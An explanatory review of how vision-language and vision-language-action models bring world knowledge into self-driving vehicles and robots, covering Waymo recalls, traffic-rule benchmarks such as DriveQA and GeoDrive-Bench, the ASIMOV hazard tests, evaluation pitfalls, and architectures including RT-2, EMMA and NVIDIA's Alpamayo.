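# Using the world knowledge of large language models in robots and self-driving vehicles: methods, checks and safety

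## What a driving system lacks and what a language model can supply

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text, including traffic codes, drivers' handbooks, accident reports and many ordinary discussions of what is dangerous and why. Robots and self-driving vehicles learn mainly from recordings of sensors and movements, which contain little of this knowledge in explicit form. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to combine language models with these systems so that the systems can use world knowledge, meaning the facts, rules and associations that a model learned from general text and images rather than from vehicle or robot data. Driving is the easiest place to study these attempts because its rules are public and regulators keep records of its failures.

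### Modular and end-to-end driving stacks

A driving stack is all the software that turns a vehicle's sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. The older, modular design splits this work into four parts. Perception finds lanes, lights, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where the moving vehicles and people will go. Planning chooses a trajectory, meaning the vehicle's positions over the next few seconds, and control converts it into steering angle, throttle and brake.

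Jiang, Huang and colleagues, in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, trace this modular design to the vehicles of the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American robot race of 2007. Industry liked it because engineers could build, test and improve each module separately. But information can be lost between modules. Suppose perception labels a flagger (a road worker who directs traffic) as a pedestrian. The planner then receives a box marked "pedestrian" with a position and a speed, but no record of the paddle in the worker's hand, and no later module can recover it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, add that later stages can amplify the noise in perception, and that hand-written interfaces adapt badly to unusual scenes.

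An end-to-end stack replaces the chain with one network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or control commands. The network usually learns by imitation. Engineers cut driving logs into short pieces, each with an input (the camera images up to some moment) and a target (where the car went in the next few seconds). Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, over a huge number of pieces, until its output is close to the targets. Some teams add reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training favors those that score well.

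In principle, nothing now gets lost at an interface. But a log records what the driver did, not why. If a recorded car drives through a red light, the cause might be a worker's signal, a broken light or a careless driver, and the target trajectory looks much the same in each case.

### Why rare situations are thin in recordings

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for "long-tail" scenarios, the field's name for situations that are each rare but come in a great many kinds (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Other filters would give a different figure, though probably still a very small one. The remaining miles cover eleven categories, including construction zones, debris, cyclists and cars cutting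 in, but there is no separate category for a person directing traffic against a signal.

Collecting more driving data helps slowly. *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out that each extra hour from a fleet consists mostly of common scenes, so rare ones cost more and more to collect. The imbalance also affects ordinary conditions such as night driving. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) reports a day-to-night data ratio of about seven to one in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset.

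Imitation learning makes this worse. The training error is usually an average over all examples, so a situation that makes up 0.03% of the miles gets roughly 0.03% of the weight. Engineers can repeat the rare examples or simulate new ones, as *RoboTron-Sim* does, but that mostly helps with situations somebody has already thought of.

Recordings are still a useful source for ordinary driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It also covers two recalls of what appears to be the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police hand signals.

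### A worker waves traffic past a red light

A self-driving vehicle may approach a red light beside roadworks where a worker in an orange vest waves it through. Much of the knowledge needed to respond correctly exists in writing.

The Washington State Legislature's *Obedience to police officers, flaggers, or firefighters* makes it a misdemeanor for a driver to wilfully refuse a lawful direction from a "duly authorized flagger". The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Obedience to signal of authorized flagger* imposes a similar duty, but limits it to a clearly marked work area or a designated traffic control zone. Written rules also describe what a flagger looks like. *Part 6D Flagger Control*, an unofficial copy of a chapter from the American federal manual on traffic signs and signals, requires a STOP/SLOW paddle, a flag or an automated device. For one-lane two-way traffic, it prohibits the use of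 hand movements alone, except by police or emergency responders. The 2009 edition of the manual, published by the FHWA, the federal highway agency, required the reflective material on a flagger's vest to be visible at 1,000 feet.

The scene is also odd under the written rules. A rule from the Washington State Legislature (2011) bars flaggers from contradicting a working signal. The crew must shut the signal off or set it to flash, except in an emergency. So a steady red light together with a waving worker suggests an emergency, a crew that skipped a step, or a person with no authority. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises the last case, asking what the car should do if the person who waves it through a red light isn't a police officer. A model that had learned only "obey the flagger" would handle this scene less well than one that had also learned the surrounding rules.

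The text leaves out details of the particular scene, such as whether the wave is meant for this lane or the next one, whether the crossing traffic can see the worker and is stopping, and how slowly the car should pass someone standing a metre from its door. Braking requires both knowledge from text and data from sensors. The formula for stopping distance, speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, is in any physics textbook. At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it gives about 32 metres. But the current speed, the grip of this road and the distance to this worker have to come from sensors, and the vehicle has to have the answer in time to use it.

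Waymo's hand-signal recall is a real case similar to the example. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, describes a robotaxi that followed an officer's directions and was then in a collision after something blocked the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives a fuller, second-hand account of the company's filing. According to that account, the car stopped as directed on 8 May 2026, and cross-traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

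On that account, the car already had the right rule. It lacked the idea that an order to stop still holds when the officer who gave it disappears behind a truck. Most people would say so immediately, and a language model would plausibly give the same answer, even if no statute spells it out. It is much harder to learn from text how many seconds to wait, or what to do if the officer never reappears.

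### From text to images to actions

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. To continue "when a flagger shows the STOP paddle, drivers must" correctly, the model has to encode something about flaggers. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings. The finished model can explain whose directions override a traffic light, but it cannot find a worker in a camera image.

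A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside words. Developers train the combined system on images paired with captions, questions and answers. Jiang and colleagues describe the hope that this training brings in commonsense associations, such as between a siren and giving way, that the labels in driving datasets often miss.

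A model may know what a traffic gesture means and still fail to recognise it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested VLMs on two small datasets of traffic gestures, one acted and one from real streets, without first training them on gestures. The models had to describe each gesture and classify it, for example as "Stop" or "Reverse". Some could interpret the gestures to a degree, but none was reliable enough to trust. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the same two datasets, so it adds little independent support. Newer VLMs may well do better.

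A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output robot or vehicle actions. Hu and colleagues write it as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of camera images, the vehicle's own state, such as its speed, and possibly an instruction in words. F is the VLM, which serves as the backbone, the pretrained network on which developers build the new model. H is the action head, which converts the backbone's internal numbers into an action a. The head may write the action as text or special tokens, compute steering or positions directly, choose among candidate trajectories, or refine random noise into a trajectory. Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the general approach for robot arms in 2023.

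Two training methods, fine-tuning and distillation, are common in this work. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task. Developers turn a VLM into a VLA by fine-tuning it on recorded driving or robot demonstrations. This can also damage abilities the model already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is useful for vehicles because a large VLM may be too slow to run several times a second on an onboard computer, while a small student can run that fast.

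### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the trajectory a model proposes with a recording. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the model's actions change what it sees next, so errors can accumulate. A car that drifts slightly to the left gets a slightly unfamiliar view, which may lead to a worse decision. An open-loop test can't reveal this problem because the recording stays the same whatever the model does.

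The commonest open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points of two trajectories:

ADE = (1/n) Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖

where p̂ᵢ is the i-th planned position, pᵢ is the recorded position at the same moment, and n is the number of positions.

In the red-light example, the recorded car might obey the worker and, at one-second intervals, be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres past the stop line. A model that stays at the stop line gets an ADE of 6 metres. A model that drives at the recorded speed but one metre further left, over the spot where the worker is standing, gets an ADE of 1 metre, a score six times better.

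Xu and colleagues object to ADE for a related reason, because it treats the one recorded future as correct when several may be reasonable. They also cite studies on nuScenes in which extending the car's past motion scored well without any camera images. In their alternative, experts rate three possible trajectories from 0 to 10, and the score measures how closely the model's output matches the preferred ones. This allows for more than one reasonable trajectory, but the test is still open-loop.

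### Where the knowledge can enter, and what to ask about it

Engineers can make the VLM the backbone of the driving policy (the function from what the vehicle senses to what it does), so that it produces the trajectory itself. They can run it alongside the stack, where it interprets the scene and passes guidance to a faster planner. They can use it only during training, not in the vehicle, to supply labels, explanations or target outputs for a smaller model. Or they can use it to translate traffic law into formal checks, which ordinary software applies to the planned trajectory.

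Anyone judging such a system must first check whether the model knows the rule for the place where the vehicle is driving, including its exceptions. They need to test this with camera images as well as written questions.

A VLM that could explain a flagger's authority before fine-tuning on thousands of hours of ordinary driving may have lost some of that knowledge afterwards, so testing the original model does not show whether the model in the car still has it.

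A model's knowledge may not affect what the vehicle does. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports this problem, as its title indicates, in models that write out their reasoning. Deployed vehicles, whatever role language models play in them, can also detect a hazard without dealing with it properly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, Waymo described vehicles that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described vehicles that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible causes for vehicles driving at speed into freeway construction zones: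 the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. More world knowledge might fix the first cause but not the second.

The model can also be wrong. It may mistake a passer-by in an orange jacket for a flagger and plan a path through a red light into crossing traffic. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on what else in the vehicle can detect the traffic and override the plan, and on how much time is left to brake.

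## Testing what the model knows about traffic rules and physical hazards

Turning at a red light in Japan can be used to test three abilities. To show that it knows the rule, a model has to state that Japan has no general permission to turn on red. To show that it recognises the scene, it has to tell from a camera image that the light is red, that no green arrow is showing and that the street is in Japan. To show that it can choose the lawful action, it has to wait. Engineers need a separate score for each ability before they build on a model, because each failure has a different fix. A model that doesn't know the rule needs the text of the rule, one that misreads the signal needs better vision, and one that gets both right but still turns needs training on decisions.

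### Written driving tests

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduces DriveQA, a benchmark built from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 American states and Washington, DC. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote multiple-choice questions from the handbooks, and people checked them and removed the ambiguous ones. That left 26,000 text questions in 19 categories. A second part has 448,000 questions about images, covering only traffic signs and right of way at junctions. Most of the images come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA lacked most traffic signs, so the researchers added 3D models of 220 American ones. They also varied the weather, light, distance and camera angle.

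On the text questions, small open models given only the question scored between 44% and 71%. GPT-4o scored 92% when it was told to reason step by step and given relevant passages from the handbooks. With the same aids, in the three categories that the team singled out as hardest, it scored 77% on speed and distance limits, 94% on parking, and 97% on right of way and lane choice.

When shown images, GPT-4o recognised 94 to 95% of the signs but scored only 51 to 60% on right of way at junctions, depending on the layout and camera angle. It scored nearly perfectly when the question described the junction in words. The two set-ups are not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of working out where each road user is in the picture. The smaller models did worst on signs such as "no stopping", "no parking", playground warnings and low ground clearance. Mini-InternVL, a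 model with 2 billion parameters, got every playground and fire-truck sign wrong.

Some of the high scores came from questions whose wrong options were easy to rule out. When Wei and colleagues made the wrong options more similar to the right one (another sign from the same category, or another number), GPT-4o's score on signs fell from 94% to 79%. It also scored 79% on a harder set of text questions.

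Training on DriveQA raised scores substantially. With both aids available before and after training, Llama-3.1 8B improved from 61% to 88% on the text questions, though it reached only 73% on those about limits. Mini-InternVL improved from 42% to 87% on simulated images. Gains were smaller outside the simulator. On 1,303 real street photographs, Mini-InternVL rose from 57% to 69%, still below the 85% that GPT-4o scored without DriveQA training.

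Training on DriveQA had mixed effects on driving tasks. In an open-loop trajectory test on nuScenes, the average error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for one model and from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for another. On BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes in which the model must name the permissible actions, training on DriveQA alone lowered the overall action score (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) from 0.55 to 0.41. DriveQA helped only when combined with training on BDD-OIA itself, raising the score from 0.71 to 0.73.

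*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, presents VLADBench, a benchmark that scores traffic knowledge, recognition and decisions separately. Its 12,000 questions cover 29 tasks on scenes from 12 public datasets. Five people annotated the scenes, spending about five minutes on each item, and two researchers checked their work. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 61 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 59. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, because a fifth of the score on most tasks is for answering in the requested format. On those tasks, a model that always uses that format and gets half the answers right scores 60.

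Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 81 on right of way and 71 on signs, lights and road markings, but 48 on choosing the next manoeuvre, such as slowing, stopping or changing lane. GPT-4o's scores followed almost the same pattern. Part of the drop may come from the answer key, since more than one manoeuvre is often sensible. Still, models are known to identify who has priority and then choose the wrong manoeuvre, so a high score on right of way is not enough to show that a model can choose manoeuvres well.

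Li and colleagues also trained a small VLM on one type of question at a time. Training on traffic-knowledge questions raised its score for decisions and planning by 18.7 points, compared with 15.3 points for training on decision questions. This suggests that rule knowledge can improve answers about what to do, although the comparison is rough because every training run also included 1.3 million general questions.

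### The same junction in six countries

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether a model recognises which country it is in, which questions based on American handbooks cannot test. It contains 5,053 four-option questions about street scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. No question names the country, so the model has to infer it from number plates, signs, road markings and vehicles, and then apply the local rule.

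The team listed 13 situations in which national rules or habits differ, including turning on red, box junctions and bus lanes, and compiled a handbook for each country. An object detector and a large VLM searched six public driving datasets for matching scenes. The VLM then turned each scene into a structured description, from which the team generated about 17,000 candidate questions. They kept the scene fixed and substituted the other countries' rules to find the questions whose answers depend on the country. This step and basic quality checks removed about two thirds of the candidates.

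The questions fall into four tasks. Perception, prediction and planning have roughly their usual meanings in driving. In the fourth task, Region, the model infers the country and answers a question about one of its rules, even if nothing in the image shows the answer.

Ma and colleagues report results for nine VLMs. Seven are open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and two are versions the team retrained with its own method, DriveOPD. They left out closed commercial models. The seven unmodified models scored between 42% and 61% overall when they answered directly. The table gives the results for the best of them, InternVL3-8B, first without and then with the relevant handbook clause in the prompt.

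| Task | China | US | UK | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 75.3 / 73.7 | 93.4 / 94.9 | 84.2 / 84.6 | 17.6 / 95.8 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 87.3 / 86.3 |
| Prediction | 67.2 / 71.0 | 73.7 / 80.6 | 64.0 / 58.4 | 62.9 / 86.7 | 70.4 / 79.9 | 80.1 / 75.0 |
| Planning | 64.7 / 83.5 | 83.0 / 88.3 | 73.8 / 75.9 | 84.5 / 81.8 | 80.4 / 82.2 | 78.8 / 72.2 |
| Region | 48.6 / 63.8 | 39.0 / 63.3 | 33.8 / 62.4 | 27.1 / 50.5 | 33.3 / 58.6 | 43.3 / 68.6 |

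The Japanese perception score of 17.6% is below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the model must have tended to choose particular wrong answers. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, a shape that means "give way" in Britain, America and China. The score rose to 95.8% when the prompt included the clause. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models often detect the sign but don't connect it with the Japanese rule. That is probably right, although the Japanese handbook they used also describes the sign, so a model could take some answers directly from the clause.

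They also sorted by hand about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3-8B and its retrained version. Not knowing a local rule accounted for 84% of InternVL3-8B's sampled errors in Japan, 77% in India and 69% in China. The rest came from misread images, wrong guesses about the country and faulty reasoning. Across InternVL3-8B and a second unmodified model, the share of errors due to not knowing a local rule ranged from 35% to 84% by country. In one example about school-warning signs, InternVL3 correctly identified Britain from the street layout, India from its auto-rickshaws and China from the number plates, but it assumed that all three use the same yellow diamond sign and gave a wrong answer for each.

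Asking the models to reason step by step without giving them the rule lowered the overall scores of five of the seven. More reasoning doesn't help much if the model starts from another country's rule. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score fell from 59% to 51%, and its score on British planning questions fell from 63% to 36%.

### When the model gets the wrong rule

Since a relevant clause helps so much, an obvious design is to look up the local rule and put it in the prompt. Ma and colleagues tested what happens when the lookup fails by giving three unmodified models either the clause that applied, an unrelated clause from the same country's handbook, or the whole handbook. On the Region task, the models scored 58 to 63% with the applicable clause and 40 to 46% with the unrelated one.

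Ma and colleagues read this drop as a sign that the models cannot check a rule against the scene. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three models scored only about 38 to 49% on the Region questions with no clause, averaged over the six countries. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the right clause, and a model that ignored the unrelated one would score about the same. The whole handbook hurt one model more. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 83% to 51% on planning, well below the roughly 70% it scored without any rule, while the other two barely changed.

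A harder version of the test would supply a relevant traffic rule from the wrong country. For example, much of the United States allows drivers to turn right on red after a full stop. A positioning error or a bad search could put that rule in the prompt of a car in Japan, where traffic keeps left and a right turn on red would cut across vehicles that have a green light. A model that compared the rule with the scene could detect the mismatch from the Japanese signs and the traffic on the left, and wait.

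A model that follows whatever traffic-rule clause it is given will make a driving error each time the lookup returns the wrong clause. Its explanation will also cite a real law, which makes the mistake harder for a reviewer to catch. Anyone who can alter the stored rules can also alter how the vehicle drives. Tests that always supply the correct clause will not reveal the problem, because a model that follows every clause without question will get full marks.

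### Household and workplace hazards

Most dangers in a home do not appear in any code of rules, so Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark starts from records of how people get hurt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with robot "constitutions", which are lists of plain-language rules that models generate from examples of undesirable situations.

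*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Its injury scenarios come from reports by about 100 American hospital emergency departments. Its workplace limits, such as how much an arm may lift, draw on safety standards for industrial robots. One model writes a scenario, another criticises it, and five human raters answer each question about the injury scenarios. The team discards items on which the raters disagree too much.

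In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must predict the most likely injury and its severity. It is then given a possible action, telling the grandmother at once, and must classify whether this removes, reduces or increases the risk and predict how severe the injury would be afterwards.

On the 319 text scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best scores on questions about actions were much lower, at 74% for how an action affects the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be after the action. Smaller versions of the models, the kind that could run on a robot's own computer, generally did worse.

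The team also tested the models on 287 short videos it had generated of situations turning dangerous. The models' accuracy was lower than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and a smaller amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury to within half a second of the human answer.

The worst results came from 164 images, each paired with a physical limit of the robot. For example, the model might have to point to the objects it may lift, given that each arm can carry 10 kg, heavier objects need both arms and nothing over 20 kg is allowed. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. A model can evidently know that heavy objects cause injuries and still fail to apply a stated weight limit to the boxes in an image.

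These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains in following safety instructions and on a benchmark of human proximity, but Google is describing its own product. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes this kind of knowledge as one layer of protection, above separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. Question-and-answer tests don't cover those systems or the robot's movements. *SayDo* (2026) moves from chat to simulated robot control to measure a failure that text-based tests miss. It uses six models and eleven tasks involving hazards such as mixing bleach with acid.

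### What can inflate the scores

Multiple choice rewards guessing. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses at random among four options for the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 61% then corresponds to k = 0.48, or slightly less than half the answers. Real models don't guess at random, as the Japanese stop signs show, so this correction is only rough.

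A model may also answer without using the images. When Ma and colleagues removed them, InternVL3-8B still scored 48.5%, compared with 61.0% when they were included. With the right clause but no image, it scored 65.5%, higher than with the image but no clause. They think this is probably because models fall back on cautious answers, such as slowing or yielding, which are often correct. A test needs scenes where the car should go, or it can't distinguish a model that knows the rule from one that always brakes.

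Open-ended questions give the model no options to choose from, but the answers are harder to mark. Li and colleagues point out that automatic scores based on matching words can be high for two sentences with opposite meanings, so they are unsuitable for distinguishing "turn" from "do not turn".

A subtler problem is that models may have seen the test material during training. Driver's handbooks and practice tests are on the open web, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Learning the rules from a handbook is legitimate, but a model that has memorised the practice questions may fail when the wording changes. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on ASIMOV-type questions, which makes high ASIMOV scores for those models less informative. In GeoDrive-Bench, the two DriveOPD models trained on the benchmark's own 5,053 questions, though without the answer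 key, so their scores of 76% and 77% are little evidence of how they would perform on new questions. The *SayDo* team is building a set of tasks that it will hold back from developers.

Models also generate and check many of the questions. GPT-4o generated DriveQA's questions and then scored highest on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped generate the ASIMOV-2.0 scenarios, and another Google model made the videos on which Gemini did comparatively well. A test from an unrelated source would be more convincing, although these overlaps don't prove an unfair advantage and human raters supplied the ASIMOV-2.0 answers.

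Experts reviewed only a 10% sample of the questions that Ma and colleagues call human-validated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the full set after agreeing with the experts on 91% of that sample. The team had adjusted Claude's instructions using the same sample, so agreement on the remaining questions may be lower. The handbooks behind the answers draw partly on Wikipedia rather than directly on statutes. According to their American clause on turning on red, the rule varies by state and locality, so an answer marked correct for "the United States" could permit a turn that is illegal in a particular city.

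### Testing one rule in two countries

For a single rule, a team can avoid most of these problems by writing its own small test. A good example is the rule on turning at a red light towards the nearer kerb, which is a right turn in an American state that allows it and a left turn in Japan.

1. Write the answer key from the current law of the named state and of Japan, with a local lawyer or driving instructor checking it. Include the exceptions, such as a "no turn on red" sign in America and a green arrow in Japan.
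2. Ask for the rule in words, with the place named and no options to choose from. Vary the wording, ask about each exception, and have a person mark the answers.
3. Show new, unpublished photographs without naming the country. Ask where the car is, what the light shows and which signs or arrows apply to its lane.
4. Show the same photographs and ask only what the car should do. Include scenes where turning is lawful and safe. Count unlawful turns separately from needless waits, because one number for both would let excessive caution hide dangerous errors.
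5. Repeat the action question with the correct clause, with the other country's clause, with an unrelated clause and with no clause. Any lawful answer that becomes unlawful under the other country's clause is a case of misplaced obedience.
6. Remove the photographs and run the action question again. If the score hardly changes, the questions are giving away the answers.

The number of scenes matters as much as the score. If a model makes no unlawful turns in n independent scenes, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. With 30 scenes the limit is about 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The scenes need to come from different junctions, because successive frames of the same junction are not independent.

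## Building the control model on a pretrained vision-language model

To make a VLA from a VLM that passes a test on turning at red lights, developers have to give it several camera views, the car's recent motion and a way to output movements, then train it on recordings of driving. They hope it will need only a few recorded examples of things such as a flagger at roadworks, because it already has a concept of a flagger from text and images.

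### From backbone to driving policy

Developers can start from a general-purpose VLM or from one with extra training on physical scenes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a backbone of the second kind, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason. Its extra training used 3.7 million questions about images and video and was meant to teach physical common sense. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.2%, against 62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general VLM of the same size. In a separate experiment with general models as backbones, one with 7 billion parameters had 11% less trajectory error than one with half a billion. The smaller model also had a different image encoder, so size may not explain all of the difference.

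The image encoder cuts each picture into small patches and turns them into tokens. In Alpamayo-R1, a 448 by 280 pixel picture becomes a 16 by 10 grid, or 160 tokens. Seven cameras with four frames each would produce 4,480 tokens, all of which the backbone has to process before it can output anything. NVIDIA's experiments mostly used two forward-facing cameras. The team also tried encoders that compress several views together, and the most aggressive of these used 8 tokens per image without increasing average trajectory error. However, an average over ordinary driving would hardly change if the compression erased the paddle in a flagger's hand.

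The model receives the car's recent motion as additional tokens, and it can receive an instruction such as "turn left" in the same way. Developers then fine-tune the model on driving logs, often with the same next-token training that produced the language model, except that it learns to predict the driver's movements instead of words.

Because imitation gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, many teams add reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts at the same scene, a scoring program rates each one, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

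### Text, tokens or a separate head

The simplest way to output a trajectory is to write its coordinates as ordinary text, for example "(4.21, 0.03)" for a point 4.21 metres ahead and 3 centimetres to the side. This needs no change to the VLM, and two decimal places limit the rounding error to half a centimetre. But generating the text is slow, because a plan with 64 positions has 128 numbers, which makes about 500 tokens at roughly four tokens per number. *Alpamayo-R1* took about 1.75 milliseconds per token on the workstation graphics card that NVIDIA used for timing. At that rate, the text would take nearly 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres.

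Action tokens shorten the output. Developers divide the range of each value into equal bins and give each bin its own token. With 256 bins between a lowest value s_min and a highest value s_max, the bin width w, the token number k and the decoded value ŝ are

w = (s_max − s_min)/256

k = ⌊(s − s_min)/w⌋

ŝ = s_min + (k + ½)w

Suppose the front wheels can turn from −30° to +30°. With 256 bins, each bin is 60/256 = 0.234° wide. A recorded steering angle of 2.10° is 32.10° above the bottom of the range, and 32.10/0.234375 is 136.96, which is rounded down to give token 136. The software decodes that token as the middle of the bin, 1.992°. The rounding error is 0.108°, close to the maximum of half a bin, 0.117°.

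For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, that error would shift the path sideways by about 30 centimetres over 30 metres if nothing corrected it. But the car makes a new plan several times a second, so the error has little time to build up. Passenger comfort is a bigger problem, because steering or braking becomes jerky when a value jumps between neighbouring bins.

Tokens have an advantage over a head that outputs a single steering value. If a parked van blocks the lane and recorded drivers passed it on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a head trained to minimise the average squared error will tend towards the middle, where the van is. A token model can give both options a high probability and pick one. However, ordinary token training doesn't account for the distance between steering values. When the recorded token is 136, the loss penalises probability wrongly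 placed on token 137 as much as probability placed on token 10, so the model has to learn from the data that 136 and 137 represent nearly the same angle.

A separate action head avoids both bins and long sequences. Diffusion heads and the closely related flow-matching heads start from random numbers and turn them into a trajectory in a few steps. In flow matching, training takes a recorded action a and a random value ε, mixes them and asks the network for the direction from one to the other:

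a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

target direction = a − ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). If the recorded acceleration is −2 metres per second squared and the random value is 1, the direction is −2 − 1 = −3. Five steps, each advancing t by one fifth, take the value from 1 to 0.4, −0.2, −0.8, −1.4 and finally −2. When the car is driving, it has no recorded action, so the network predicts the direction from the backbone's internal state. Different random starting values can lead to different reasonable trajectories, to the left or right of the van.

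NVIDIA found that generating 127 action tokens one after another took 222 milliseconds, while five flow-matching steps took under 9. In a second comparison, a token model that packed the whole trajectory into six tokens was almost as fast as flow matching. Flow matching still had a slightly lower trajectory error, 0.64 metres against 0.68. It also kept 97% of its trajectories within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44% for the token model, and drove about twice as far in simulation between at-fault incidents.

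### RT-2 and EMMA

*RT-2* (2023), by Google DeepMind, introduced the term VLA. The researchers wrote the movements of a robot arm as text tokens and trained existing VLMs to produce them, without adding parameters. They kept images and text from the web in the training data, so the same network learned to answer questions about pictures and to move an arm.

Its most informative tests used objects and instructions that were absent from the robot data. The team asked the arm to put an object on a particular number or icon, or to pick up the smallest item on the table. The arm often succeeded even though no demonstration had taught those commands, so the meaning of the number or icon had to come from the web data. A version that wrote a short plan first could choose a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer. The web data did not supply new movements, so the arm picked up the rock with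 the same kind of grasp it had learned from demonstrations. Similarly, a car might stop for a signal that is absent from its recordings, because it has learned to stop from other examples, but still be unable to reverse out of a closed lane if no recording includes that manoeuvre.

Google has since replaced RT-2 with its Gemini Robotics models. In version 1.5, a VLM plans the task and a VLA carries out each step.

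Waymo applied the text approach to cars in *EMMA* (2024), which it built on Google's Gemini. EMMA produces all its outputs as plain text, including the planned trajectory, the positions of surrounding objects and the layout of the road. The prompt determines which of these it produces. Waymo reports that one model trained on several of these tasks matched or beat models trained on each task alone. It also acknowledged that EMMA had serious drawbacks, since it could take in only a few camera frames, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing. OpenDriveVLA, a 2025 research model, also writes its waypoints one after another, but according to *Alpamayo-R1*, OpenDriveVLA starts from structured vision-language tokens rather than from camera images alone.

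EMMA, Waymo's prominent attempt at the all-text design, was a research model. The design that Waymo described for its own vehicles in December 2025 still includes a VLM trained from Gemini for rare and complicated scenes, but pairs it with a faster encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data.

### NVIDIA's Alpamayo models

Alpamayo has the most detailed public description of any driving VLA. NVIDIA reported nearly all of the figures below, often from its internal data, and outside researchers have not reproduced most of them.

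The models output a short explanation and a trajectory. NVIDIA calls the explanations "Chain of Causation". A typical one is that the car is moving to the right within its lane to keep clear of construction barriers. NVIDIA adopted this format because existing datasets were full of vague advice to be careful, remarks about sunny weather, and explanations that relied on events that had not yet happened.

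To make an explanation, an annotator first watches two seconds of video, ending just before the driver reacts, and lists what could matter, such as a red light or a cyclist. The annotator sees the next six seconds only after making this list, then chooses the driver's decision from a fixed set of options and writes a sentence linking it to the listed factors. People labelled or checked about a tenth of the data. The team used large VLMs such as GPT-5 to label the rest from the video and the car's recorded motion. World knowledge can therefore enter Alpamayo through both the backbone and the explanations written by a larger model, and the reported results do not separate their effects.

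The trajectory head predicts acceleration and curvature (how sharply the path bends) for 64 moments a tenth of a second apart, and a simple formula for vehicle motion converts these into positions. Recorded positions contain sensor noise, and the team found that training on them directly often went badly.

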